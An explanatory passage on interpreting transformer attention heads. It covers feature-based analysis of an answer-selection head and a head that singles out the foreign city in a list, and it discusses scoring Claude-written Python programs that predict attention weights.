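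This could be one general behaviour or many separate ones with a similar structure. Luger and colleagues multiplied the "correct answer" feature's direction by the head's key matrix and looked for other features that point the same way after the same multiplication. The closest ones also mark relevant content, in a wider range of texts. These features are nearly at right angles to one another in the residual stream, so the head's key matrix is what aligns them. The query side gave a similar result. In the line-width head, by contrast, the features closest to a year feature are all about years.

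The researchers' best guess is that the answer-selection head has a single, broad behaviour, but they aren't fully convinced. With 10 million features in the dictionary, some will be close together by chance. Those features wouldn't be expected to share a theme, but "relevant content" is loose enough that many features could seem to fit it. The researchers examined only a handful of examples, and without a more precise description of the behaviour, they can't say what would count as an exception.

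Earlier work on Chinchilla had the opposite problem, a description that was too general. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* reports that three dimensions of the queries and keys were enough for the "correct letter" heads to work normally on questions with options A to D. These dimensions seemed to represent an option's place in the list. But when the researchers replaced the labels with random capital letters, the same dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the loss, so the heads depended partly on the letters A, B, C and D.

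### A country and the city that doesn't belong

The fourth head attends mostly between places, and sometimes involves names of people and teams. At first, its attention pattern looked odd. In a text about basketball, it attends from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets" to "Kidd", although Jason Kidd is best known as a Nets player. In another text, it attends from "Ivory", the first word of "Ivory Coast", to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh".

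The basketball example suggested that the head might avoid pairs that belong together. Luger and colleagues wrote sentences to test this. The head attended from "Madrid" to Messi rather than to Modrić, who played for Real Madrid. It attended from "Europe" to Zambia, the only listed country outside Europe.

They then generated 185 sentences that each list five cities and state that all are in a certain country, although one is foreign. In 98 per cent of the sentences, the country attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. If the head's attention did not depend on which country a city belongs to, this would happen about 20 per cent of the time.

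The head could produce this result by giving foreign cities higher scores or by giving the country's own cities lower ones. To find out which, the researchers recorded the head's query vector for each country and its key vector for each city in short, neutral sentences. They subtracted the average country query and the average city key, which removes any general tendency to attend to cities, and compared the directions of the remaining vectors. A country's query had an average cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and 0.01 with those of other cities. The head therefore lowers the scores of matching cities and has almost no effect on the scores of other cities. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities have a positive similarity, 0.17 on average, so the head's query and key matrices reverse the sign.

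The foreign city gets the most attention because the other cities have lower scores going into the softmax. Suppose each of five cities starts with a score of 3, and belonging to the country takes off 2. If only one city is foreign, it gets a weight of 0.65 and the other four get 0.09 each, ignoring the other words. If all five belong to the country, each gets 0.2, so the weight on a matching city more than doubles although its score hasn't changed.

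This may be one reason the pattern is hard to see in ordinary text. In some examples, the head attends between places in the same region with no odd one out. Other examples don't involve places at all, and many are hard to classify even for someone who knows what to look for. Luger and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of what the head does, even with places.

### Zambia at the word "a"

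The attention from "Ivory" to "a" makes more sense in terms of features. The text is about a trip to Zambia, and Ivory Coast is the only other country it mentions. The largest contribution to the score in the QK attribution pairs an "Ivory Coast" feature at "Ivory" with a "Zambian" feature at "a". The head again connects two places that don't belong together, though the token "a" alone doesn't show the link to Zambia.

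The researchers tested this by replacing Ivory Coast with other places and measuring the attention weight on "a".

| Place in the text | Attention weight on "a" |
|---|---|
| Ivory Coast | 0.87 |
| Zambia | 0.08 |
| Lusaka, the capital of Zambia | 0.10 |
| 51 other African countries (median) | 0.27 |

The low weights for Zambia and Lusaka fit the account well. The median for other countries is about three times as high, as expected if the head suppresses only matching places. But it is still far below the original 0.87, so something more specific to "Ivory" must explain much of that weight. Because changing a word also changes everything the model computes from it, removing the "Zambian" feature from the head's key at "a" would test more directly whether that feature attracts the attention.

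The only earlier word connected with Zambia was "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit organisation. To explain how a Zambian feature had reached the word "a", Luger and colleagues ranked all the model's heads by how much they attended from "a" to "chikumbuso". They found an earlier head that attends there and writes the Zambian features that the later head reads. Researchers call this K-composition because the output of one head becomes part of another head's key. The same thing happens when an early head marks "Sally" as the name of an aunt.

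A heatmap would show only that "Ivory" attends to an article in an unrelated phrase, which a reader might dismiss as noise. The experiments explain a good part of where the head attends, but not what it writes or how the model uses the result.

### Testing a rule for a whole head

To check an account of a head against every example, researchers need a rule precise enough to be wrong. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, had Claude Sonnet 4 write such rules as short Python programs. Claude saw a summary of a head's attention patterns on simple children's stories and wrote a program to predict the attention weights from the text alone. The researchers then scored the programs on other stories by the overlap between the predicted weights $\hat{A}_{ij}$ and the real ones:

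$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \min(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j} \max(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}$$

A perfect prediction scores 1. The best program for each head scored an average of 0.69 in GPT-2 Small, 0.74 in TinyLlama and 0.79 in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters.

These averages overstate how well the programs explain the heads, because many heads attend mostly to the first token. If a head always gives that token a weight of 0.8, a program that puts all the attention there scores 0.8 / 1.2 = 0.67 without explaining where the other 0.2 goes. Also, the best program for a head was usually one that Claude had written for a different head. In TinyLlama, the programs written for the head itself scored 0.39 lower on average than the best ones.

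Hayes and colleagues also replaced the models' real attention patterns with the programs, starting with the heads that had the highest overlap. In TinyLlama, replacing up to about a quarter of the heads harmed predictions about as much as removing them. They take this as a sign that the first heads they replaced were mostly attention sinks with little effect on the output.

A program of this kind would have trouble with the Zambia example. It would need to identify "chikumbuso" as Zambian and determine that an earlier head had moved this information to "a". A rule written in terms of features could refer directly to the "Zambian" feature at "a", but it would still have to predict when that feature is active.

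A rule for a whole head also has to cover competition between positions. Luger and colleagues point out that a head could attend to one kind of word if it is present and to another kind if not, by giving the first kind higher scores. Suppose a name scores 6, a pronoun 3 and the first token 0. With all three in the text, the name gets a weight of 0.95 and the pronoun 0.05. Without the name, the pronoun gets 0.95. The pronoun's QK attribution adds up to 3 in both cases, so you couldn't tell from it that the head uses pronouns only as a fallback. Luger and colleagues studied one pair of positions at a time, and they don't know how often heads work this way.
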